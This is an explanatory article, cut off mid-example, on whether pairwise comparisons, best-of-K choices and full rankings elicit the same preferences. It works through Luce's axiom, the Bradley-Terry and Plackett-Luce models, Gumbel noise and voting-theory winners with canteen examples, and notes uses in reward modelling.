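# Do full rankings, best-of-K choices and pairwise comparisons elicit the same preferences?

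## What are the three formats, and what would it mean for them to agree?

Preference elicitation means asking people about a set of options to learn which they prefer. Researchers commonly use one of three formats: they show two options and ask which is better (pairwise comparison), show several and ask which is best (best-of-K choice), or show several and ask for all of them in order (full ranking). Researchers can safely choose a format for convenience only if people express the same preferences in all three.

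Whether the formats agree matters to psychologists, who use all three to test theories of judgement, and to economists, who use surveys to value things that have no market price. *Valuing Multidimensional Environmental Changes with Contingent Ranking* (Bergland, 1995) compares surveys in which a respondent accepts or refuses a single offer with surveys in which she ranks many combinations of environmental goods and prices. A ranking yields more information per respondent, but Bergland reports that people find long rankings hard and that the statistical models of the results are often poor.

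More recently, developers of AI systems have also begun to use pairwise comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model, which scores any response, to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

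### What the respondent sees and what the researcher records

A canteen serves curry, pasta, salad and soup. For a pairwise label, a researcher shows a diner two dishes, say curry and pasta, asks which is better, and records the answer as one bit. Four dishes make six pairs, so six questions cover the menu.

In a best-of-K choice, where K is the number of options shown, the diner sees all four dishes and names the best. The record is one of four names and doesn't show how the diner would order the other three. (AI developers also use "best-of-K" for sampling K outputs from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. Here it always means a person's answer.) In a full ranking, the diner puts all four dishes in order, and the record is one of 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. With ten dishes there would be 3,628,800.

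A rough way to compare these records is to assume that the diner has one fixed order in mind and count the sets of dishes for which an answer settles which dish is best. Four dishes form eleven sets of two or more. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) gives a count of nine out of eleven when the respondent marks both the best and the worst option, a format that lies between choice and ranking. The same counting works for the other formats.

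| Question | Possible answers | Bits | Sets, out of 11, whose best dish the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of the four is best? | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Which is best and which is worst? | 12 | 3.6 | 9 |
| What is the order of all four? | 24 | 4.6 | 11 |

The table makes the ranking look better than it is, because it assumes a fixed order. Six separate pairwise labels can come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and only 24 of those fit an order. The other 40 contain a circle, such as curry over pasta, pasta over salad and salad over curry. A diner who fills in a ranking cannot report a circle, even if her pairwise choices would have contained one.

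### Why the answers have probabilities

Colonius notes that a participant who meets the same set of options several times will typically vary her choice, perhaps because her preference fluctuates or because similar options are hard to tell apart. In Echenique and Saito's example, Alice likes wine better than beer and usually chooses it, but sometimes chooses beer. She always chooses wine over soda. The useful description of Alice's choices is therefore a set of probabilities, some close to a half and some equal to zero or one.

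Probabilities also arise when each person's preferences are fixed but people differ. If 70 diners in 100 always prefer curry to pasta and the other 30 always prefer pasta, a diner picked at random chooses curry with probability 0.7. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) allows either interpretation. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) suggests that many economists call such models rational because they are thinking of a randomly picked member of society, and argues that the case for calling them rational is much less obvious when the randomness lies within one person. A survey that asks each person each question only once cannot distinguish the two cases.

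For either reading there is one object from which a researcher could work out the answers in all three formats: the probability of each complete ordering of the options. This is the ranking distribution. Suppose a diner's order of the four dishes varies from day to day as follows:

- on 50% of days: curry, pasta, salad, soup
- on 30% of days: pasta, curry, soup, salad
- on 20% of days: salad, curry, pasta, soup

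The remaining 21 orders never occur. If the researcher asks for a ranking, these percentages are the probabilities of each answer. If he asks for a choice between curry and pasta, the probability of curry is the share of days on which it ranks above pasta, 50% + 20% = 70%. If he asks for the best of the four, the probability of curry is the share of days on which it ranks first, 50%. The 70% and the 50% are probabilities of different events, so the gap between them doesn't mean the formats disagree.

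The general rule has the same form. The probability of choosing option x from a set is the total probability of all the orders in which x stands above everything else in that set, and *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) states it this way for any collection of sets. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, writes it out for three options. For curry, pasta and salad, with P for the probability of a choice and r for the probability of a ranking, his equations become:

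P(curry over pasta) = r(curry, pasta, salad) + r(curry, salad, pasta) + r(salad, curry, pasta)

P(curry is best of the three) = r(curry, pasta, salad) + r(curry, salad, pasta)

The upper line is for the pairwise comparison, where curry can rank anywhere above pasta. The lower line is for choosing the best of three.

These sums are correct, but applying them to people requires assuming that someone choosing from a few options consults her ranking of all the options and takes the highest one available. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020) state this assumption as an axiom in *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*. But a real diner may choose between two dishes by smell, and consider price and calories only when she has to rank four. In that case each format has its own ranking distribution, or the pairwise answers have none, and the sums no longer hold across formats.

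### Luce's axiom and the models that use it

A ranking distribution over four options has 23 free numbers, and over ten options it has more than three and a half million. Researchers therefore tend to assume something simpler, and the classic assumption comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. As Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, put it, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on the other items available. In symbols, for options i and j in a set S, and leaving aside probabilities of zero:

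P(i from S) / P(j from S) = P(i from {i, j}) / P(j from {i, j})

The diner with three orders violates this axiom because her odds of choosing curry over pasta are 7 to 3 when only those two are on offer and 5 to 3 when all four are. So Luce's axiom is a much stronger condition than the existence of a ranking distribution.

Luce thought of the axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) support this view by proving that the axiom holds exactly when a person chooses only among options that are optimal under some preference and breaks ties between them at random in a suitably consistent way. Critics find the axiom too restrictive. Their standard example, which Fang and colleagues mention, is the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. Then a blue bus is added, identical except for its color.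 We would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses. But the axiom requires the odds of car to red bus to stay at one to one, so if the two buses are equally popular, the commuter drives only a third of the time.

When the axiom holds and no probability is zero, a researcher can give each option a single positive number v, its strength, and write every choice probability in terms of strengths. For pairs this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Option i beats option j with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength:

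P(i over j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

With K options on show, the denominator takes in all of them:

P(i is best) = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

If curry, pasta, salad and soup have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, curry beats pasta with probability 4/7 (about 57%) and is the best of the four with probability 4/10. Multiplying all the strengths by the same positive number doesn't change these probabilities. An option's utility, written u, is the logarithm of its strength, and the pairwise probability depends only on the difference uᵢ − uⱼ. In a reward model, u is the score of a response.

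For rankings, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ordering as a series of separate choices. The person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and goes on until one is left. For four options, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3, 4 is:

v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) × v₂ / (v₂ + v₃ + v₄) × v₃ / (v₃ + v₄)

With the strengths above, the order curry, pasta, salad, soup has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, which is about 13%. The reverse order has probability 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7, or about 1%.

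The same strengths appear in all three formulas, which makes the model attractive for comparing formats. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, estimate one set of utilities from either full rankings or top choices, which they call "choice-one" observations. But the ranking formula requires an extra assumption. Luce's axiom concerns choices, and Bamber and colleagues point out that he needed a separate Ranking Postulate to extend it to rankings. Bergland also warns that the axiom alone does not make choosing and ranking interchangeable.

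### Four senses of agreement

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) consider measuring Alice's taste in food either by a series of pairwise comparisons or by a full ranking. They write that there is "a sense in which" a fully rational Alice would give the same answer both ways, but that in practice the results are very unlikely to match, because the order of a list and the framing of a question sway both people and language models. Formats can agree in at least four senses, and the same data can show agreement in one sense but not in another.

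In the simplest sense, formats agree when one person gives the same answer in each. If a diner picks pasta over curry on Monday but ranks curry above pasta on Tuesday, her two answers disagree. People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice, so some disagreement will occur however well the formats match.

A researcher can instead pool everyone's answers and check whether each format gives the same average order of options, from most to least popular. The formats can agree in this sense even when many people contradict themselves. Suppose 100 diners choose between curry and pasta, and a week later rank all four dishes. Sixty choose curry in the pairwise question and 60 rank it above pasta, but only 36 diners do both. Another 24 switch from curry to pasta, and 24 switch the other way. Nearly half the diners have contradicted their earlier answer, yet the average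 order is unchanged. We would expect these numbers if every diner favoured curry with probability 0.6 and decided afresh each time.

Requiring the same estimated utilities is a stricter test on pooled data, because the distances between options must match as well as their order. The researcher fits a model to the answers from each format and compares the gaps. Pairwise labels might put curry 0.8 above pasta and pasta 0.4 above salad, while rankings give 0.4 and 0.2. The order is the same, but each gap is half as large. This pattern is consistent with people having the same tastes but answering more noisily when they rank, which researchers call a difference in scale. A difference in scale alone could not explain one gap shrinking while the other grew.

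Finally, the formats may yield the same probabilities, meaning that one distribution over rankings fits them all. A researcher can test this without a model of utilities, by comparing the share of people who choose curry over pasta in a pair with the share of rankings that put curry above pasta, and the share who pick curry as their top choice with the share of rankings that put it first. The diner with three orders shows why this deserves a separate test. Her answers in every format come from one distribution, so her probabilities agree. Yet a researcher who assumes Luce's axiom will estimate the utility gap between curry and pasta at log(7/3) = 0.85 from that pair and at log(5/3) = 0.51 from her top choices. The estimates differ only because her choices violate Luce's axiom.

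Which sense of agreement matters depends on the use. A canteen that has to drop one dish needs the formats to agree only on the average order, whereas a dietitian advising a single patient needs them to agree for that patient. An economist estimating how much people would pay for cleaner water uses ratios of utilities, so her estimate doesn't change if one format shrinks all the differences in utility by the same factor. That shrinkage can matter to the developer of a language model, because reinforcement learning generally responds to the size of the differences between reward scores as well as to their order.

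## When must the three formats agree?

The three formats must agree if, for example, a person's pairwise labels, best-of-K choices and rankings all follow the Plackett-Luce model with the same strengths. A single ranking distribution then accounts for all three. A researcher with enough data will estimate the same utilities from any format, although the person's answers may still vary from day to day.

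### Adding up the six orders

Suppose three options, A, B and C, have strengths 5, 3 and 2. A person ranks them by picking the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. She picks A first with probability 5/10 and then B over C with probability 3/5, so she gives the order A, B, C with probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.30. We can calculate the probabilities of the other five orders the same way.

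| Order, best to worst | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5/10 | 3/5 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 5/10 | 2/5 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 3/10 | 5/7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 3/10 | 2/7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 2/10 | 5/8 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 2/10 | 3/8 | 0.075 |

A ranks above B in three of these orders (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B). Their probabilities add up to 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.625, or 5/8. The Bradley-Terry formula for a direct comparison of A and B gives the same value, 5/(5 + 3). A comes first in two orders, with total probability 0.300 + 0.200 = 1/2, and the formula for the best of three also gives 5/10. The other two pairs match the Bradley-Terry formula too, with probability 5/7 that A ranks above C and 3/5 that B ranks above C.

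This is no accident of the numbers. A can finish above B in two ways. Either A comes first, or C comes first and A then wins what is left of the contest. Writing the two cases in symbols, with V for the sum of the three strengths:

P(A above B) = v_A / V + (v_C / V) × v_A / (v_A + v_B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

C drops out because, when C is ranked first, the odds between A and B stay the same. This also holds for longer lists. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) point out in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* that if you remove any options from a Plackett-Luce ranking, the order of the rest still follows a Plackett-Luce model with the same strengths. When only two options remain, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

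The estimated utilities therefore agree too. From pairwise labels, a researcher would estimate that A's utility exceeds B's by log(5/3) ≈ 0.51. Top choices give the same difference, log(0.5/0.3).

### A race between alarm clocks

Adding up orders is impractical for long lists, but a neater proof covers any number of options at once. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives the proof's central step and credits the result to Holman and Marley.

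We can picture each option as having an alarm clock that rings once, at a random time. However long a clock has been silent, it is just as likely to ring in the next minute as it was in the first. The strength of option i, vᵢ, is the rate of its clock. With time in hours, strengths of 5, 3 and 2 for A, B and C mean that their clocks ring after 12, 20 and 30 minutes on average. The probability that clock i is still silent at time t is e^(−vᵢt). The person's ranking is the order in which the clocks ring.

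Consider the best-of-K choice first. Clock i wins at time t if it rings at that moment while all the others are still silent. Adding this up over all possible times gives:

P(i rings first) = ∫₀^∞ vᵢ e^(−vᵢt) × ∏_{j≠i} e^(−vⱼt) dt = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

This is Luce's formula for the best of K. The time already elapsed doesn't change the remaining clocks' rates, so after the first ring they in effect start a new race, and the next one to ring is a Luce choice from the remaining options. Repeating this until the last clock rings gives the Plackett-Luce formula for the whole ranking.

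A pairwise label corresponds to switching off every clock except A's and B's. These two still ring at the same times, because the clocks don't affect one another. So A rings before B with the same probability in the full race as in a race between just the two, namely v_A / (v_A + v_B).

Economists and machine-learning researchers usually write the same proof in terms of utilities. The ringing time of a clock with rate v is E/v, where E is the ringing time of a clock with rate one. Taking the logarithm and changing its sign, so that early ringing becomes a high value, gives:

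−log(E/v) = log v − log E = u + noise

The clock that rings first therefore belongs to the option with the highest sum of utility and noise. The noise, −log E, follows the Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential. The noise falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and has a longer tail on the high side. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) presents the Plackett-Luce model in this form and describes the standard discrete choice models of economics as the same model restricted to top choices.

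### Why the noise has this shape

The idea of adding noise to a fixed value is older than Luce's axiom. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value to a person varies from moment to moment, and that the person picks the option with the highest value at the time. He assumed that the variation follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), but was open to other shapes.

If people use the same noisy values in all three formats, any version of Thurstone's model gives a single distribution over rankings, so the probabilities agree across formats. Luce's formulas describe those probabilities only for certain noise distributions, and in 1959 Luce asked which ones. Holman and Marley found that the formulas hold for Gumbel noise, and in 1965 Luce and Patrick Suppes recorded the conjecture that they hold for no other reasonably well-behaved distribution.

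Yellott proved a strong version of this. He assumed that each option has its own independent noise, drawn from the same distribution. When people choose from a set of three options and from every pair within it, the model is equivalent to Luce's axiom only if the noise is Gumbel, up to a shift or rescaling. The same holds for more than three options.

The result does not hold for pairs alone. Negated Gumbel noise also gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because the difference between two independent draws has the same distribution when both are negated. Some distributions with no obvious relation to Gumbel noise also give these probabilities. Yellott cites one whose formula fills at least a page, and remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. So even if the Bradley-Terry model fits pairwise labels perfectly, the same people's top choices may not follow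 Luce's formula.

Suppose the noise is normal and the utilities are set so that A again beats B with probability 5/8 and B beats C with probability 3/5. A then beats C with probability 0.716, compared with 0.714 under Bradley-Terry, a difference that only an enormous experiment could detect. But A is the best of the three with probability 0.517, whereas Luce's formula gives 0.500. A researcher who estimated strengths from the pairwise comparisons and used them to predict top choices would be off by nearly two percentage points, even though all of the person's answers came from one ranking distribution.

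Yellott also gives a reason one might expect Gumbel noise. Imagine a person choosing a drink from one serving each of coffee, tea and milk, and then from ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that she should choose coffee with the same probability both times. Yellott proves that among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise have this property for every number of copies. The clocks show why Gumbel noise works. If coffee, tea and milk have strengths 5, 3 and 2, ten coffee clocks produce their first ring at rate 50, ten tea clocks at rate 30 and ten milk clocks at rate 20, so the choice probabilities stay the same. If the noise instead had an upper limit, then with enough copies at least one serving of each drink would have noise close to that limit, and she would choose the drink with the highest utility nearly every time.

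This is a weaker requirement than Luce's axiom because it multiplies every option equally, whereas the blue bus example duplicates only one. But the argument also assumes that the noise is independent across ten identical cups of coffee. That is plausible if the noise comes from where the person happens to look, but much less plausible if it comes from how much she feels like coffee.

### What the agreement assumes

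The proof depends on three assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

One condition is Luce's axiom within each set. The odds of choosing A over B must be 5 to 3 whether or not C is on offer. In the race, this means that each option has its own clock and the clocks are independent. If a diner's appetite for noodles varies from day to day, the clocks for two noodle dishes will tend to ring early on the same days, and the axiom will generally fail. It can also fail for a population whose members each obey it but give the options different strengths.

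The next assumption is that the person uses the same strengths at every stage of the ranking. Han and Xu list this as a separate condition, under which the ranker must choose from the remaining options at each step as she would if they were the only ones on offer. Suppose a tired respondent chooses her first place carefully, with strengths 5, 3 and 2 for A, B and C, and then fills in the other two places at random. She still puts A first half the time, so her rankings agree with her top choices. But she ranks A above B with probability 0.60 instead of 0.625, and A above C with probability 0.65 instead of 0.714. Whether people really do rank the lower places less carefully is an empirical question.

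Luce's axiom for choices doesn't guarantee this step, even for a person who always consults one ranking. In an example from Yellott's 1980 paper on ranking, a person has four options and chooses each option in any set with equal probability, so her choices satisfy Luce's axiom with equal strengths. The Plackett-Luce model would then give each of the 24 orders a probability of 1/24. But she could also produce twelve of the orders three times as often as the other twelve without changing any of her choice probabilities.

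For example, suppose the orders A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C become more likely, and A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D become less likely by the same amount. A and B take the top two places in all four orders. If a set contains both A and B, the higher of the two is chosen, and A is higher as often as before. If it contains just one of them, that one is chosen in all four orders. If it contains only C and D, the higher of those is chosen, and C is higher as often as before. Only the full rankings change, with A above B and C above D now occurring together more often. This is why Luce needed the separate Ranking Postulate that Bamber and colleagues discuss.

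With three options there is no room for such a pattern. B stands above C in the orders A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. Removing the two orders that have B first leaves only A, B, C, so for any ranking distribution:

P(A, B, C) = P(B over C) − P(B is the best of the three)

In the example, this gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Pairwise labels and top choices therefore determine the whole ranking distribution for three options, provided that all the answers come from the same distribution. If those labels and choices also satisfy Luce's axiom, the rankings must follow the Plackett-Luce model.

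The remaining assumption is that the person uses the same strengths in every format. This is an empirical claim about people, so it can't be proved mathematically. Suppose a diner considers only taste when comparing two dishes, which gives dishes A, B and C strengths of 5, 3 and 2, but also considers price when ranking all three, which gives them strengths of 3, 5 and 2. Her pairwise labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and her rankings fit the Plackett-Luce model perfectly, but her favourite is A in pairs and B in rankings. Detecting this difference requires data from both formats.

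The rates in the clock proof are the same in all three formats only by assumption. A researcher who pools pairwise labels and rankings in one Plackett-Luce fit makes the same assumption. To test it, the researcher has to ask the same people, or comparable groups, in more than one format and compare the answers.

### Ranking from the bottom up

So far the person has filled in her ranking from the top. She could instead name the worst option first, then the worst of those that remain, until only the best is left. Luce found in 1959 that, under his axiom, the direction makes a difference, even though a finished ranking looks the same either way.

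To keep the pairwise answers the same, a person who picks the worst option must use weights of 1/v. Calling B the worse of A and B means the same as preferring A, so it should have probability 5/8, and weights of 1/5 for A and 1/3 for B give exactly that. With a weight of 1/2 for C, she names C as the worst of the three with probability:

(1/2) / (1/5 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 15/31 = 0.4839

She then names B as the worse of the remaining two with probability 5/8, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.3024. Repeating the calculation for the other orders gives a new ranking distribution.

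| Order, best to worst | Picking the best each time | Picking the worst each time |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3000 | 0.3024 |
| A, C, B | 0.2000 | 0.2304 |
| B, A, C | 0.2143 | 0.1815 |
| B, C, A | 0.0857 | 0.1161 |
| C, A, B | 0.1250 | 0.0922 |
| C, B, A | 0.0750 | 0.0774 |

A now comes first with probability 0.3024 + 0.2304, or about 0.533, instead of 0.500. Every pairwise probability is unchanged. For example, A ranks above B with probability 5/8 in both columns. So a researcher who compared the two sets of rankings only pair by pair would miss the difference in first places.

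*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) extended Luce's result. Yellott restates the theorem for three options. Suppose a person ranks them from best to worst and from worst to best, building each ranking from independent choices. If one ranking distribution in each direction accounts for both her choices and her rankings, and each preference order has the same probability in both directions, then she must be completely indifferent between the options.

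The proof is short. The pairwise answers force the weights for "worst" to be 1/v, as above. If we then set the two probabilities of the order A, B, C equal and simplify, we are left with:

v_B² = v_A × v_C

An order is therefore equally likely in both directions only if the strength of the middle option is the geometric mean of the other two. This explains the pattern in the table. For A, B, C, the square of the middle strength is 9 and the product of the other two is 10, so the probabilities nearly match. For B, A, C, these values are 25 and 6, and the gap between the probabilities is more than ten times as large. The condition can hold for every order only if all three strengths are equal, in which case each order has probability 1/6 in both directions. With more than three options, the two directions also agree on every order only if all the strengths are equal, while with two options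 they always agree.

Yellott traces the theorem to the shape of the noise. Picking the option with the lowest value is the same as flipping the sign of every value and picking the highest. This also flips the noise, which changes the distribution of Gumbel noise because it is asymmetric. Since only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom for three or more options, a person whose best choices satisfy the axiom cannot also satisfy it when she picks the lowest of the same noisy values. Normal noise is symmetric, so flipping doesn't change its shape, but it doesn't satisfy Luce's axiom in either direction. For A's first places it gives 0.517, about halfway between the 0.500 and 0.533 that Luce's axiom gives for the two directions.

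The direction in which a person ranks the options changes the distribution of her rankings only if she makes a fresh choice of the worst remaining option at each step, with weights 1/v. If her clocks have all rung, she already has a complete order in mind, and writing it down starting from the last leaves the distribution unchanged. A still comes first half the time, and C comes last with probability 0.514, not the 0.484 that the weights 1/v require. Yellott describes how fresh choices with these weights can arise if the person reverses the utilities but not the noise, which amounts to starting a new race in which each clock has rate 1/v. Her choices of best and worst then both satisfy Luce's axiom, but the two ways of ranking still give different distributions because the choices come from different races.

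Yellott reports from a computer search that, for three options, the probabilities of an order in the two directions never differ by more than 0.05, a difference he considers practically impossible to detect in an experiment. It would be hard to detect in a small laboratory study, but a large online survey could collect enough rankings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.500 and 0.533 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who looked only at how often A came first would need about 3,600 rankings in each direction.

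For longer lists, the difference can be much bigger. Suppose there are ten options, one with strength 9 and the others with strength 1. The strong option beats any one of the others with probability 9/10, whichever way the person ranks. If she repeatedly picks the best remaining option, the strong option comes first with probability 9/18 = 0.50. If she repeatedly picks the worst, it comes first only if it survives nine eliminations. With m ordinary options still in the list, it survives the next elimination with probability m / (m + 1/9), and multiplying these probabilities for m from 9 down to 1 gives 0.74. Two groups could therefore give identical pairwise answers but rank the favourite first at very different rates, because one group ranked from the top and the other from the bottom.

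## Can the formats point to different winners when nobody contradicts themselves?

Yes, and three groups of people with fixed tastes are enough to make it happen. Suppose a canteen can make its curry mild (A), medium (B) or hot (C), and every diner answers every question from one unchanging order:

- 40% of diners: A, B, C
- 35% of diners: C, B, A
- 25% of diners: B, C, A

If the canteen asks for the best of the three, mild wins with 40%, ahead of hot with 35% and medium with 25%. If it asks about pairs, medium beats mild by 60 to 40 and hot by 65 to 35, and hot beats mild by 60 to 40. The top choices give the order mild, hot, medium, and the pairwise comparisons give the reverse.

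No diner answered inconsistently. Everyone who names mild as the best of three also prefers it in both of its pairs. But a best-of-three choice records only first places, and medium has few of those, although no diner puts it last. In voting theory, mild is the plurality winner and medium is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. Both winners can be computed from full rankings, so a researcher who collects rankings still has to decide which winner to report.

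More data won't remove the conflict. A researcher who assumes Luce's axiom will estimate from the top choices that mild's utility exceeds medium's by log(40/25) = 0.47. If she fits a Bradley-Terry model to the three pairs, with equal numbers of answers for each, she will find medium ahead of mild by 0.61. That model predicts that medium will take about 45% of the top choices and mild about 25%, but medium actually takes 25% and mild 40%.

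### What the Bradley-Terry fit returns

The pairwise answers alone show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong here. Under the model, the odds of B over A must equal the odds of B over C times the odds of C over A. The diners' odds are 1.5 for B over A, but the other two odds multiply to 1.86 × 1.5 = 2.79.

In such a case, the fit ranks the options by their Borda scores, according to a theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). The theorem assumes that the researcher knows every pairwise probability and that the model can give each option any score. An option's Borda score is its average share of the vote against a randomly drawn rival, which is 62.5% for medium, 47.5% for hot and 40% for mild. The survey says this rule favours broadly acceptable options over those with strong but narrower support, which is why medium comes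 first.

The result also depends on which pairs the researcher asks about. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the preference information in such data consists of one probability for each pair that people compared. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the nearest set of probabilities that the model can produce, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the canteen never asks diners to compare mild with hot, the model can match the other two pairs perfectly, with strengths of 1 for mild, 1.5 for medium and 0.81 for hot. It then ranks mild above hot, although 60% of the diners prefer hot to mild.

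Pairwise labels sometimes produce no winner. Suppose 40% of diners rank the options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each diner's ranking is consistent. If diners instead choose their favourite of the three, A wins with 40%.

### The red bus and the blue bus

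The commuter who drives half the time gives another case in which the formats differ. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, credit this kind of objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, writing in 1960. We can describe the commuter with four orders, each occurring on a quarter of days:

- car, red bus, blue bus
- car, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, car
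- blue bus, red bus, car

The commuter ranks the car above each bus on half of the days and the red bus above the blue bus on half of the days, so the pairwise labels show a three-way tie. But when all three are available, the commuter takes the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, so the car leads each bus by two to one in top choices.

The commuter's choices violate Luce's axiom, but they all come from one distribution over rankings. So a violation of the axiom is not evidence that the formats elicit different preferences.

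In terms of the alarm clocks, the two buses' clocks tend to ring close together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study this with a probit model, which is Thurstone's model with normal noise, and they allow the noise for different options to be correlated. Suppose the car and the buses have equal average utility and equally variable noise, the car's noise is independent, and the two buses' noise has correlation ρ. Every pairwise probability is then 1/2, whatever the value of ρ. The probability that the car is best of the three is:

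P(car is best) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

This gives 33% when ρ is 0, 43% when ρ is 0.8 and 50% when the buses are perfect substitutes. The correlation can therefore be inferred from the top choices but not from the pairwise labels.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give the same probabilities for every pair. But best-of-three choices determine the model, apart from changes that can't affect any choice, such as adding the same amount to every utility. To prove this, they first work out the probabilities of the six possible orders of each set of three options. Each probability is the share of a two-dimensional bell curve that lies in one of six slices, and only one curve gives those six shares. They then join the results for different sets through the pairs those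 sets have in common.

### What each format leaves open

Very different populations can have the same pairwise probabilities. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares a population in which all six orders are equally common with one split evenly between A > B > C and C > B > A. Every pairwise comparison is tied in both populations, but a third of the first population ranks B first and nobody in the second does. Populations can also have the same top choices but different pairwise results, as in the last two rows of the table, where A loses both of its pairs in one population and wins both in the other.

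| Population | A over B | A over C | B over C | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders equally common | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% A, B, C; 35% C, B, A; 25% B, C, A | 40% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 40% A, C, B; 35% C, A, B; 25% B, A, C | 75% | 65% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 35% |

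The difference matters to a canteen that can cook only two curries. Serving mild and hot gives every diner their favourite in the evenly split population, but in the population with all six orders, any two curries leave a third of the diners without theirs. The canteen can't work out which population it has from pairwise labels.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues also study which measures of disagreement can be calculated from pairwise data. They prove that calculating the variance of an option's rank, a common measure, also requires top choices from sets of three. For B, this variance is 0 in the split population, where B always comes second, and 2/3 in the uniform one.

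Extra assumptions can close these gaps. One is the Plackett-Luce model, under which the pairwise probabilities determine everything else. Ouaguenouni and colleagues also discuss single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The three groups of curry eaters fit this pattern, since nobody puts medium last. Anyone who prefers mild to medium must have mild as her favourite, so mild's 40% against medium is also its share of first places. Similarly, hot's 35% against medium is its share of first places, leaving medium with 25%. A researcher who knew that the preferences were single-peaked could predict the top choices perfectly from the pairs, but the two formats would still have different winners.

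Pairwise labels and top choices together determine the ranking distribution for three options but, as Yellott's example showed, not for four. With four options, the distribution has 23 independent numbers, and top choices from all eleven sets of two or more options provide only 17 (six from the pairs, eight from the sets of three and three from the full set). The economists Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik, and later Peter Fishburn, also pointed out this limit. With ten options, choices from every possible set provide 4,097 numbers, while the ranking distribution has more than three and a half million.

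Researchers also cannot always predict choices from large sets by studying smaller ones. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for any size k there are two populations that make the same choices from every set of up to k options but differ on some set of k + 1.

### Could one ranking distribution explain the answers?

Consistent preferences can produce different winners, so detecting a real conflict requires a stricter test. The basic test is regularity, which holds when adding an option never raises the probability that someone chooses an existing one. Any distribution of rankings satisfies it, because a person who ranks A above both B and C must also rank A above B. In the curry example, mild takes 40% against medium alone and 40% of the three-way choices, which is the highest share regularity allows. If mild took 45% of the three-way choices, at least 5% of the diners would have to name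 it the best of three but choose medium over it in a pair. Some experiments have found choices that violate regularity.

With three options, the choice probabilities can come from a single distribution over rankings exactly when they satisfy regularity. The earlier formula, which subtracts a top-choice probability from a pairwise one, gives a value for each of the six orders. These values always add up to one and reproduce the original choices, and regularity ensures that none of them is negative.

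A researcher with only pairwise labels can still run a weaker check. A person with a consistent order can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", so the shares of people who agree with each can add up to at most 200%. In the circular majority above, the shares are 65%, 75% and 60%, which add up to exactly 200%. If all three were 75%, they would add up to 225%, and no distribution of rankings could produce them.

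With four options, regularity is no longer enough. Suppose people choose A with these probabilities:

- 50% from A and B
- 40% from A, B and C
- 40% from A, B and D
- 20% from all four

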